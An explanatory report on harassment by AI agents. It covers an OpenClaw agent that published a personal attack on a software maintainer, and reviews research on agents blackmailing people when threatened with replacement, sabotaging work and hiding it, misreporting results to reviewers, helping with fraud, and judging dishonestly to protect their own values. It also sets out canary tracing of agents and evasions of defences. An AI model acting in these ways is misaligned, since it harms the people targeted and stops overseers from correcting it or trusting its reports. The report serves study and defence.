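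The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before the agent published it. The statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but this appears between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". The operator says that when the agent reported the hostile reaction to its article, they replied only that it should "act more professional". The operator therefore knew about the dispute by then, but left the agent running for six days and has not explained why.

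Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. By the time of his fourth post, the agent was no longer active on GitHub.

### The persona file

An OpenClaw agent reads a persona file called SOUL.md at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. The agent can also edit the file, and the default version invites it to. The version the operator released contained the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", and an instruction not to let humans or other AI systems "bully or intimidate" the agent. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it read: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

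The file contained no instructions to attack anyone, retaliate or look into critics, and one line recommended "charm over cruelty". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, since it contained none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

Still, the file is a plausible cause of the attack, although the file alone doesn't prove it. An agent told that it is "right" and must not back down has a reason to treat a closed request as bullying, and this one also had a blog and an operator who didn't want to be consulted. An investigator could test this explanation by rerunning the rejection with and without lines such as "Don't stand down", but would first need to know which model was running that night, because the operator kept switching models.

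### Who wrote the attack

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving the attack, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. He based these estimates on personal judgment rather than calculation.

The best evidence against a human impostor is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the article eight hours into that period. It produced two posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, with extensive research and obvious factual errors. Their style was typical of AI text, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes, a less orderly argument and a different kind of apostrophe. In support of the impostor theory, Shambaugh cites an early study which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook,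 a social network for AI agents. That makes impersonation believable in general, but it doesn't explain how a person could have kept this account active for 59 hours.

Most of this evidence does little to show whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent following an order would have left the same traces. Shambaugh acknowledged this in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview the Casualty Actuarial Society published later in 2026. He said that the attack took up only one or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

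The evidence that the agent acted alone is weaker. The operator says it did, and the agent wrote in a later comment that its operator told it to stop arguing only after the incident. But in the same comment the agent claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh puts little weight on it. He argues that a troll would not have apologised after a single attack, and that an attentive operator would have removed the article after the apology. Yet the operator could have ordered an attack, been surprised by the reaction and then told the agent to behave. The operator says they did tell it to be more professional.

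Even if the agent acted alone, someone or something had made its persona file combative. Several lines look like the operator's work, including the misspelt "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment". Others look like AI writing, and the operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" or the line on free speech was added to the file. The operator had connected the agent to Moltbook early on, so it may have picked up ideas there. Shambaugh does not divide his 75% between these possibilities. He thinks the operator wrote some lines, the agent added and changed others, and the operator then let the dispute continue.

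### The case for doubt

The operator is anonymous, and no one can verify their statement or confirm that the persona file they released is the one in use on 11 February. The agent published a matching version without the last few lines, but the operator controlled the agent and could have supplied it. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that without the prompt, nobody knows that the agent was autonomous. Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, accepted that the agent was running on OpenClaw. But he also wrote, in a passage quoted by Longterm Wiki, that it would be trivial to prompt a bot to do this while staying in full control.

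Shambaugh pointed out that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such an article when asked through their websites. A reader of his second post replied that the operator could have asked for an emotional argument against discrimination instead of a hit piece and got much the same text, probably without a refusal. That possibility is a problem for the label "directed", because the operator would have requested only a passionate defence of AI contributors and the agent would have added the personal attack.

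Another reader thought the article's tone differed too much from the rest of the agent's blog, and suspected that a person was playing a character. *Morning Later* is indeed much calmer, although it describes similar obstacles. But the agent wrote it after apologizing, and may already have received the advice to act more professionally.

*Morning Later* also gives a reason to doubt that the operator was entirely absent. The agent planned to "wait for your decision" on the PySCF warning and asked whether to reopen its request from a different account. "You" seems to mean the operator. If so, the agent left at least some decisions to a person, yet it did not ask before publishing an attack. This may be because the operator habitually told it not to ask about comments, or because the operator ordered the attack.

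The sceptics have not shown that the operator ordered the attack. There is no direct evidence of an order, and an unplanned attack fits the set-up well. A 75% chance of autonomy is therefore reasonable, but it depends heavily on the word of the operator, who has a motive to deny responsibility. Shambaugh is more confident in the summary at the head of his posts, where he states flatly that the agent wrote the article "autonomously", than his own odds justify. The operator could settle much of the doubt by releasing the complete session logs and the edit history of the persona file. The model providers could then check parts of those logs against their own records.

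### What each explanation does to the classification

The same article falls into different categories depending on who started it.

| Explanation | Working label | Google DeepMind | MIT repository | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone | Unrequested abuse | Misalignment, or a poorly fitting mistake | AI or "other"; intentional if it served a goal | AI failure |
| The operator ordered the attack | Directed abuse | Misuse, if the model's developer did not want such content | Human, intentional | AI misuse |
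| The operator saw the agent's draft and approved it | Unrequested text that a person chose to publish | Unclear, because misuse requires an instruction | Human or "other", intentional | AI misuse |
| A person posing as an agent prompted a chatbot for it | Directed abuse | Misuse, on the same condition | Human, intentional | AI misuse |

If a person wrote every word, the article was ordinary human abuse and belongs in none of these schemes. Shambaugh counts an operator who only approved the attack as having directed it. That makes sense for assigning blame, but it obscures whose idea the attack was. If the operator only approved the agent's draft, the case would show that an agent can come up with an attack unprompted and that human review doesn't stop an attack the reviewer likes.

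Who wrote the persona file doesn't change any of the labels, but it affects how far the operator could have foreseen the attack. An operator who writes "Don't stand down" has chosen to make the agent combative, much as xAI did with Grok's instructions in July 2025. If the agent added the line itself, the operator's main decision was to leave the file unmonitored when the agent could edit it.

### Does the degree of autonomy matter?

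Shambaugh called the choice between malicious operators and poorly supervised agents "a distinction with little difference". In his final post he wrote that the degree of autonomy interests safety researchers but doesn't change what the case means for everyone else. He argues that either way, personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace, and one person with a hundred agents could now target thousands of people. He adds that if an agent can behave this way by accident, someone can easily make one do so on purpose.

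He is right about the reputational damage. An employer who finds the article will read the same accusations whoever started it, and GitHub would have the same reasons to remove it. The target also has the same trouble finding someone to hold responsible.

But Shambaugh's own experience shows that the difference can matter to a target. He writes that he was well prepared because he already knew the author was an AI agent, so he did not take the rant as a sign of an obsessive person who might hurt him physically. A target needs to know whether a hostile person is behind such an attack, since a person with a grudge may try again by other means. On Shambaugh's figures, there is a 25% chance that a person was behind this attack, though that person would not necessarily be dangerous.

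The answer also determines what the case shows. If the agent acted alone, the case shows that an agent with a fairly mild persona file can attack a stranger. It also suggests, as Shambaugh says, that a malicious operator could get the same result deliberately. If the operator ordered the attack, the case shows that agents make harassment easier, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they attack people unasked. Shambaugh says it matters little whether the agent acted alone, but his description of the case as a first-of-its-kind example of "misaligned AI behavior in the wild" depends on it having done so.

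Which safeguards would work also depends on whether the operator ordered the attack. Requiring the operator to approve each post might have stopped an attack that nobody ordered, but it wouldn't stop an operator who wanted one. Shambaugh asks for rules that would identify AI agents, trace them to their operators, make operators liable and oblige platforms to enforce these requirements. Those measures could help in either case, which may be why the distinction seems small to him.

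In his first post, Shambaugh urged people who run agents to check what their AI had been doing. This advice is useful mainly because an agent may do harm that its operator never ordered. The right fix also depends on how the persona file became combative. More careful wording might be enough if the operator wrote the combative lines, but if the agent added them, the operator would need to lock the file or review every edit. This agent's file already told it to notify the user of any change, yet the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" had appeared.

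## What changes when agents take many steps without human review

Agents could make abuse more common without changing its nature, because they act often and nobody reads what they write. They could also produce some forms of abuse that a chatbot showing text to its user cannot. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found some support for both ideas. They sorted 695 recorded failures of AI systems into 12 types, then compared cases where the user took part throughout with cases where the agent took the lead. All 12 types occurred in both groups, but the agent-led cases included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the system. The cases came from public databases and covered failures of every sort, so they don't show how often agents abuse people.

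### The chance of at least one abusive act

Let p be the chance that a single step is abusive although nobody asked for abuse. The chance that the step is clean is then 1 − p. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that n steps are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one abusive act is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np. An agent that is ten times safer per step but takes ten times as many steps therefore has almost the same overall risk.

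The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose that p is 1 in 100,000, that an agent takes 200 steps a day, and that human review, where there is any, catches 90% of abusive steps before they take effect.

| Period | Steps | Chance of at least one abusive act, without review | With review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 200 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 30 days | 6,000 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
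| One year | 73,000 | 52% | 7% |

An owner who watched this agent closely for a month would probably see nothing wrong, yet the agent is slightly more likely than not to abuse someone within a year. If 50,000 people each run such an agent, then each day the agents take ten million steps and commit about 100 abusive acts, which review would reduce to about 10. The increase comes entirely from the number of steps, since no agent has become more hostile.

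### Why the steps are not independent

The average of 100 acts a day holds whether or not the steps are independent, because averages add up, but the 52% figure depends on independence. Suppose instead that 99 agents in every 100 never abuse anyone, while the hundredth has a combative persona file and commits an abusive act once in every 1,000 steps. The average is still 1 in 100,000, and 50,000 agents still commit about 100 acts a day. But an agent picked at random now has only a 1% chance of abusing someone within a year, while each of the 500 combative agents does so about 73 times. Someone could then stop nearly all the abuse by finding those 500 persona files, whereas if every agent had the same rate of abuse, every owner would have the same reason to worry.

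Abuse can cluster in time as well. If all 50,000 agents run on the same model, one bad update could produce 10,000 abusive acts in a day after 99 days with none. The average would again be 100 a day, but a review team sized for 100 cases a day could not handle 10,000 at once. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 followed this pattern because a single change to its instructions affected many threads at the same time.

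Agents can also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied coding agents that could read a shared record of earlier submissions. In one experiment, the record contained another agent's cheat, labelled "accepted", labelled "rejected" or unlabelled, with 84 agents in each condition. The "accepted" label led agents to cheat. These agents cheated on programming tests rather than attacking people, but an agent that reads how a hostile message got another agent's code accepted might similarly learn that hostility works. Clusters of misbehaving agents also occur outside such experiments. Redwood Research found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had attacked the same company in July 2026.

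The simple formula therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the long-run total if p is known, but a poor one for any particular agent or day.

### How fast software can post

On 31 January 2026, an account called Hackerclaw posted 4,999 messages in one minute on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count comes from *When Agents Talk* (2026), an analysis by the research group 10a Labs of 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. The messages repeated a slogan that included the words "No more humans". In a second campaign that day, Hackerclaw and a similarly named account posted 1,884 messages with hidden instructions for other agents, 1,018 of them within one minute.

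10a Labs thinks that one person probably ran both campaigns by posting through the network's programming interface, before Moltbook introduced a test to keep such posts out. The flood therefore shows how fast posts can be sent, but it is not evidence of how hostile agents are. It also wasn't abusive content as defined here, because the slogan attacked no one in particular. But a flood at that rate aimed at one person would fill their inbox before they could block the sender.

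The same study classified 8,453 posts, or 3.7% of the total, as toxic, a category that covers harassment, insults and hate speech. People write the persona files of Moltbook's agents and can post through their accounts, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents abuse people without being asked to. The 5,295 posts in the "No more humans" campaign could also make up more than half of the toxic total, depending on how the classifier labeled them.

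### Harmless steps that add up

The formula treats each step as either abusive or clean, but harassment often can't be judged one step at a time. One message asking a programmer to reconsider a decision is normal, but the fortieth after a clear refusal is harassment, even if the wording hasn't changed.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of research on agent security, use the term "unsafe action chains" for actions that look harmless individually but do damage together. They are mostly concerned with files, money and machines. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, give a hypothetical example closer to abuse, in which a company tells an agent to reduce customer cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-inducing messages reduce cancellations, and it sends more of them until it is harassing customers. A filter that checked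 each message separately might pass them all. There may be no single step at which the harassment began, in which case no value of p describes the risk. A useful check would have to look at everything the agent had sent to the same person.

Several agents can produce the same result without any of them persisting. If 300 agents with different owners each leave one critical comment on a programmer's work, the programmer receives 300 comments, but each owner's log shows only one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that the risks of groups of agents can't be worked out by adding up the risks of single ones. Crowds of people have long harmed individuals online in this way, but a human crowd forms only when many people care enough to write. The 300 agents might all respond to the same rejected request because they share a model and a task.

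### Publication, research and memory

When an agent can publish, its user may learn what it wrote after everyone else. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compare a journalist to whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love in 2023 with people who lost access to an Amazon service in 2025 because of a coding agent's actions. The journalist could close the window, but the Amazon customers had never dealt with the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the same model can fail in different ways on the same task, depending on how much it does before a person is next involved. If so, part of what looks like a new kind of harm comes from the operator's choice of settings, and with a different setting a published attack would have remained an unpleasant draft.

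An agent with a browser can also research its target, as MJ Rathbun did before it attacked Shambaugh. In a British government safety test in July 2026, an agent researched the volunteers behind a real software project and then used invented identities to press one of them to accept malicious code, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. A chatbot without such tools can use only what it learned in training and what the user has typed. Research makes an attack more damaging, because a threat that mentions someone's employer is harder to dismiss than a general insult. It also makes attacks differ from one another, so a platform that looks for repeated text is less likely to catch them.

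Memory can keep an agent hostile from one session to the next. A chatbot without saved memories starts each conversation afresh, but many agents write notes for later use, and some, such as those on OpenClaw, can rewrite their persona files. If an agent notes after a rejection that a certain maintainer is prejudiced, it will read that opinion as background the next time it starts. If the note raised the chance of abuse in the invented example from 1 in 100,000 steps to 1 in 100, the agent would commit about two abusive acts a day until someone deleted it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues note that a harmful instruction can also sit unused in memory, beyond the safety checks that applied when it arrived. Hostility could even outlast the agent that first recorded it, since *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents passed knowledge to one another unprompted and then acted on it.

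How often agents actually hold grudges is unclear. MJ Rathbun had a blog full of complaints it had written, but it apparently never attacked Shambaugh again.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

The target of an attack can see the agent's account but usually not the person behind it. The company that hosts the model knows which customer paid for each request, but it doesn't see what the agent did with the reply. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two. It works in four steps:

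1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it. They call this content a "canary".
2. The body notes when the agent read it.
3. It asks the companies that host models to search their logs for the canary within a short period around that time.
4. A company that finds a match identifies the customer's account, and can then warn the customer, suspend the account or respond to a court order.

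The simplest canary is a made-up reference number in a message. If the operator isn't trying to hide, the number appears unchanged in the company's log. In Chocron and colleagues' tests, a plain text search found every reference code they had put into a conversation. This method might well have worked on MJ Rathbun, which kept checking its discussions on GitHub after the attack.

An operator trying to avoid detection can have incoming text rewritten before the model reads it, which would destroy a reference number. The proposal then relies on features of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. Each feature is common on its own, so the authority secretly picks several, and the company looks for sessions that contain most of them. The table shows results for five features when nobody tried to evade detection.

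| What the agent was doing | Features required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversing | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Reading web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Solving hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low rate of false matches would flag many innocent conversations. Suppose that 100,000 conversations were in progress on a company's servers during the search period, and one belonged to the agent. About 1,500 others would match by accident. When the search used nine features and required six to match, the rate of false matches fell to 0.2%, but that would still leave 200 innocent conversations, and the search missed about a fifth of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues describe the output as a ranked list of candidates for further review. That is the right way to treat matches from feature-based canaries,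 and it would be wrong to suspend an account on a match alone.

The test conditions were also fairly favourable to the method. A language model wrote the 200,000 conversations. In the other two settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to recognise. Rewriting reduced the success rate, especially in conversations, although heavy rewriting also tended to make the agent worse at its task.

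Other limits come from the design. The method requires a hosting company that keeps logs and cooperates, so it can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on their own computer. Someone also has to expose the agent to a canary while the agent is still active. The search ends at an account, which may be in a false name. If the operator switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun's did, the authority has to ask each one.

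Without such a system, tracing is slow and incomplete. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published in September 2026, Cable, Chiu and colleagues described agent traffic dating back to March or earlier and could link only some of it to OpenAI. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers are also hard to trace and that ordinary investigation can solve individual cases. But they argue that agents could cause incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them one at a time.

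### Experiments on agents that threaten people

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests are the best-known evidence that agents may coerce people without being told to. In the main scenario, an agent working for a fictional company learned that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Nobody instructed it to use this information. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

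These models are all old now. Anthropic has since investigated why its own models behaved this way, in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on patterns from its original training text and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

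Anthropic first tried to reduce this misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests. Averaged over three tests, including one for blackmail, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI refused, it fell to about 3%. But training on test-like scenarios did little for behaviour in other situations, so a good test result can be misleading. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing a moral dilemma, reduced misbehaviour on the tests just as far and did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

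heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. The result is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5 itself, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 the same way, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

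Outside researchers got mixed results in 2026. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models, 48 times in all, and found no blackmail. Only 24 of those runs used the blackmail scenario, so the result is compatible with a blackmail rate of up to about 12%. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

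*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), published in November, used open Qwen models with 8 and 27 billion parameters. The agent had 11 messages in its inbox and could read and send emails for up to 22 turns. With no goal in the system prompt, it used blackmail in 11 of 60 runs (18%). With a goal that put results above ethics, it did so in 23 of 60 (38%). None of the three other goals tested raised the rate. This supports the idea that an operator's instructions can make coercion more likely without mentioning it, although these were small models trained specially for the study.

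The newest large set of simulations is *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which covers 14 models from six companies. The researchers devised situations in which an agent could do harm, had another AI system play the people and computer systems around it, and read the transcripts. When a scenario produced bad behaviour, they typically ran it 20 times per model and had a third model sort the results. The four failures they chose to present were secret sabotage, help with fraud, deliberate mislabelling and coaching people to disclose confidential information. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an experiment it objected to in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. None of the four failures mainly involves threats or insults, so these rates don't directly measure abuse. They do show that some current agents still act against their instructions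 and conceal it, at least in scenarios designed to bring this out.

#### Are the scenarios too contrived?

The usual objection is that researchers build these scenarios to produce misconduct. The 2025 test supplied a motive, a secret and a deadline. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for failures and adjusted the details to suit particular models. They warn that a low rate for another model may mean only that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would have made it misbehave. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model that never misbehaved could still have a true rate of 16%.

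Some models may also recognise when they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of the 20 sabotage runs that it might be under evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion made little visible difference. In the November experiment, telling the Qwen models that the scenario was real also made no clear difference, but these models already rarely mentioned being tested, so there was little suspicion to remove.

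Because of this objection, the experiments can't be used to measure the overall risk of abuse, but they can still estimate part of it. The chance p that a step is abusive is roughly the chance that a tempting situation arises, multiplied by the chance that the agent gives in to it. The experiments estimate only the second. In the invented example, p could be 1 in 100,000 because a tempting situation arises once in 2,000 steps and the agent gives in 2% of the time. Even with a rate of 96% in a test, p could be far lower if such situations almost never occur. The test rates are therefore not the risk of being blackmailed by an office assistant, because that risk also depends on how often tempting situations arise.

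A contrived scenario is still good evidence of what an agent will do if the situation arises, and people do reject agents' work and replace them. With enough agents running, even rare situations will occur regularly. The July safety test mentioned above was only partly contrived, because the volunteer was a real person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the agents had open internet access and that some safety filters were off. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that an AI system asked to hack will hack, and that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Her point is fair for the hacking but applies less well to the fake identities, since the institute said that nobody had specifically told the agent to deceive a real person.

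### How automation enlarges directed abuse

People who want to hurt someone can also use the abilities that make an agent's unrequested abuse worse. *Agents of Chaos* tested this on a live agent called Ash. A researcher pretended to be Ash's owner, described an invented emergency that included defamatory claims about a named man, and told Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its entire mailing list and other people too. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. The researcher had very little work to do because Ash handled the distribution, and the impersonation would have made Ash's real owner look responsible.

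Agents can also do the research that abuse relies on. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped its user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. In another, it searched an ex-wife's files to compile a dossier for a divorce settlement, then hid the evidence of what it had done.

During a long task, an agent can also continue past the point where it would otherwise have refused. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulated founder who had paid himself $35,000 while closing his company. GPT-5.5 sent his investors a misleading figure, drafted a reply that left out the payment and deleted the line that recorded it. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In a similar run, the same model spotted the problem and declined to send the first notice. Models differed widely, from DeepSeek V4, which tampered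 with the company's records in all 20 runs, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never did. The simulation involved fraud rather than abuse, but a harassment campaign can also be split into tasks that look just as ordinary.

Speed probably matters more for directed abuse than for unrequested abuse. An agent rarely abuses people by accident, however fast it works, but when someone orders the abuse, every step can contribute to it, and the only limits are the software's speed and what the platform allows. J. Nathan Matias expects both unintentional and directed harassment by agents to become more common, and asked publicly in November whether anyone was collecting examples (Matias, 2026).

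### One reviewer and many actions

The 90% catch rate in the example above is invented, like the other numbers, and may be optimistic. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people who check automated recommendations come to accept them without real scrutiny. Supervisors become less ready to take over as the system performs better. In some of their 695 cases, supervision lapsed while the system still seemed to be working well. They don't report how often reviewers miss harmful actions by agents, and without that rate nobody can say how much protection an approval button provides. If reviewers caught half of the abusive acts in the example instead of 90%, 50 a day would get through instead of 10.

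The workload alone makes a high catch rate unlikely. Suppose a reviewer spends ten seconds on each step and works eight hours without a break. That reviewer could check 2,880 steps a day, enough to cover about 14 agents, so 50,000 agents would need roughly 3,500 reviewers. If 1 step in 100,000 were abusive, each reviewer would see an abusive step about once every 35 working days. Approving some 100,000 harmless steps in between would probably make them pay less attention.

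Showing reviewers fewer steps would help with both problems. If only 4 of an agent's 200 daily steps send or publish anything, a reviewer who sees only those could cover 720 agents at the same ten seconds a step. The reviewer would also see an abusive step more than once a day, which would give them a reason to keep looking. Wang, Zhu and colleagues likewise call for controls between full delegation and approval of every step. But a reviewer who sees only single messages will miss harassment that builds up from individually harmless ones. To catch it, they would also need to see what the agent had already sent to the same person and whether that person had asked it to stop.

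Effective review also depends on whether the reviewer sees the action or only the agent's description of it. In one of the sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that the experiment had finished successfully but left out that it had disabled the part it disliked. It disclosed this only when the simulated manager asked whether the run had used the approved files. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have approved the run. Approval rules can also fail if the software doesn't enforce them. The Amazon agent bypassed a two-person approval requirement for changes because it had inherited an engineer's access.

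Given these numbers, companies will be tempted to have other AI systems do the reviewing, since their attention doesn't lapse after 100,000 harmless steps. But Lynch and colleagues also found that an AI reviewer may base its verdict on what it expects the verdict to lead to. They asked models to judge whether an AI system had followed its instructions, using transcripts in which it had refused on moral grounds, so the correct answer was always no. When the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic would use its answer to discourage such refusals in future models, it answered wrongly in 85.6% of cases. When they reversed the consequence, the figure was 16.7%. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the wrong answers to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to answer. Models from other companies were wrong much less often, but the researchers had chosen transcripts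 about issues on which Claude models tend to have strong views.

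## What incident records show

In the largest count so far, deliberate misuse accounts for a little under half of the AI incidents in public databases. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Editors choose the incidents for the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, while the OECD's monitor groups news reports. Using the MIT repository's list of risks, the study classified 3,828 incidents (43%) under malicious actors and misuse and 13% under AI safety and failures.

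The other 44% fall in domains such as discrimination, privacy and misinformation. Few are likely to involve a person who set out to do harm with AI, because the study's coding rules place such cases in the misuse domain. Attacks on AI systems themselves are an exception, since the repository lists them under privacy and security.

The study also coded whether each incident arose from misuse or from the purpose the provider intended, and whether there was a person between the system's act and the people it harmed. Those labels fit the question better than the risk domains do. The paper gives no totals for them or for toxic content, but the data is public, so someone could count them. But the share of incidents labelled as misuse would not equal the share in which a person directed the abuse. Under the coding rules, as under Google DeepMind's definitions, a man who orders a fake nude from a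 nudify app is not misusing it, because he is using it as the provider intended.

The share of misuse also depends on which incidents a study includes. Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to compare incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US securities regulator, so most of their analysis covers the 1,901 incidents that involved a company with suitable filings. In this smaller set, the share of incidents in the misuse domain falls from 43% to 8%, and the share in safety and failures rises from 13% to 30%. The main reason is that the records of 1,706 misuse incidents list no organisation that provided or deployed the system.

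MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers only the AI Incident Database, tags about half of the incidents as "intentional", close to the 43%, though the tag can also apply to an AI system pursuing a goal. The tracker also links around half of the incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images, so fake media that people requested probably makes up much of the record.

Abusive content is hard to separate out from these totals. The misuse domain covers propaganda, mass surveillance, cyberattacks and investment scams as well as fake nudes. Allmendinger and colleagues coded the Gemini message as toxic content, but their rules put intimate deepfakes under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The AI Incident Database gives counts for five risk types, apparently the most common. Lack of capability or robustness has the most incidents, with 253, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation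 has 193. Toxic content is not listed, so it presumably has fewer than 84 incidents, the count for the smallest listed type.

### Agents that did harm without an attacker

Records of agents seem to show the opposite. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe ROGUE-AI, a project for which they collected reports of agents built on language models that took an action through a tool and caused harm or served an attacker. They checked 253 reports against the most detailed sources they could open and kept 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.

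Of the 199 incidents on the list, 72 did real harm outside demonstrations and tests, and 62 of those (86%) had no attacker. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, so nearly all had an attacker by design. The remaining 38 came from developers' own evaluations and from reports of attack campaigns. The list has 13 incidents without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker increased much less over the same period, from 50 to 59.

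The 86% comes from comparing accidents with hijackings, in which an attacker turns another person's agent to their own ends, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Wang, Alam and colleagues deliberately excluded cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, so ROGUE-AI would not include an operator ordering an agent to harass someone. The figure is therefore not the share of all agent harm that nobody intended, and it doesn't measure how unrequested abuse compares with directed abuse.

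### Rerunning incidents with and without the suspected cause

A news report usually says what an agent did without showing why. ROGUE-AI tests the suspected cause by rebuilding an incident offline in two versions, one with the hazard that the report blames and a matched control without it. If H is the hazard and h is the harm, the effect of the hazard on a given model is

τ = Pr(h | H present) − Pr(h | H absent)

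A value above zero means the hazard makes the harm more likely. In July 2025, for example, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. In the rebuilt version of this incident, an agent has to fix a bug, and running the project's tests wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. A program then checks whether the records still exist, because agents often misreport what they did. The models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs.

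Wang, Alam and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents, using AI agents for most of the work, and ran them on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, the reported harm occurred in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. They also tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set.

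The paper also reports that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications, or 96 of 108. The five models reproduced 57 of these in the main runs. The researchers reproduced the rest by trying older or weaker models and adjusting some replications, for instance by giving the agent more turns. The 89% figure shows that most of the reported mistakes are possible, but the range of 18% to 33% is a better guide to what the five tested models do.

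Hidden instructions now cause less harm than ordinary hazards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of 138 runs with untrusted instructions, but in 26% of runs without an attacker. Malicious software components led to harm more often than either, in 49% to 73% of runs. For three of the five models, replications with an attacker of any kind caused slightly or clearly more harm than those without one.

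ROGUE-AI examined why agents had caused harm by returning to 208 harmful runs, changing one thing at the harmful step and letting the same model choose again. At least one change removed the harm in 118 runs. In 94 of those, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard. This explanation of accidents may not apply to abuse. If MJ Rathbun acted alone in looking up a programmer's record and writing a personal attack, the agent had hardly overlooked a hazard.

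### Which defences worked

The researchers also ran about half of the replications with defences taken from the incident reports or from vendors' fixes. In some cases, they then altered the replication to get round the defence. For instance, one check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but did not read attachments, so the researchers asked for the balances as an attachment. The table adds up the results for all five models.

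| Defence | How it works | Runs with harm | Runs with harm after a change designed to evade the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | Tells the model which text to distrust, or has another model watch its actions | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools | Restricts what tools can do, for example through lists of allowed actions or spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
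| Data-flow tracking | Follows where data came from and where an action would send it | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation | Asks a simulated user, who approves only what the task requires | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

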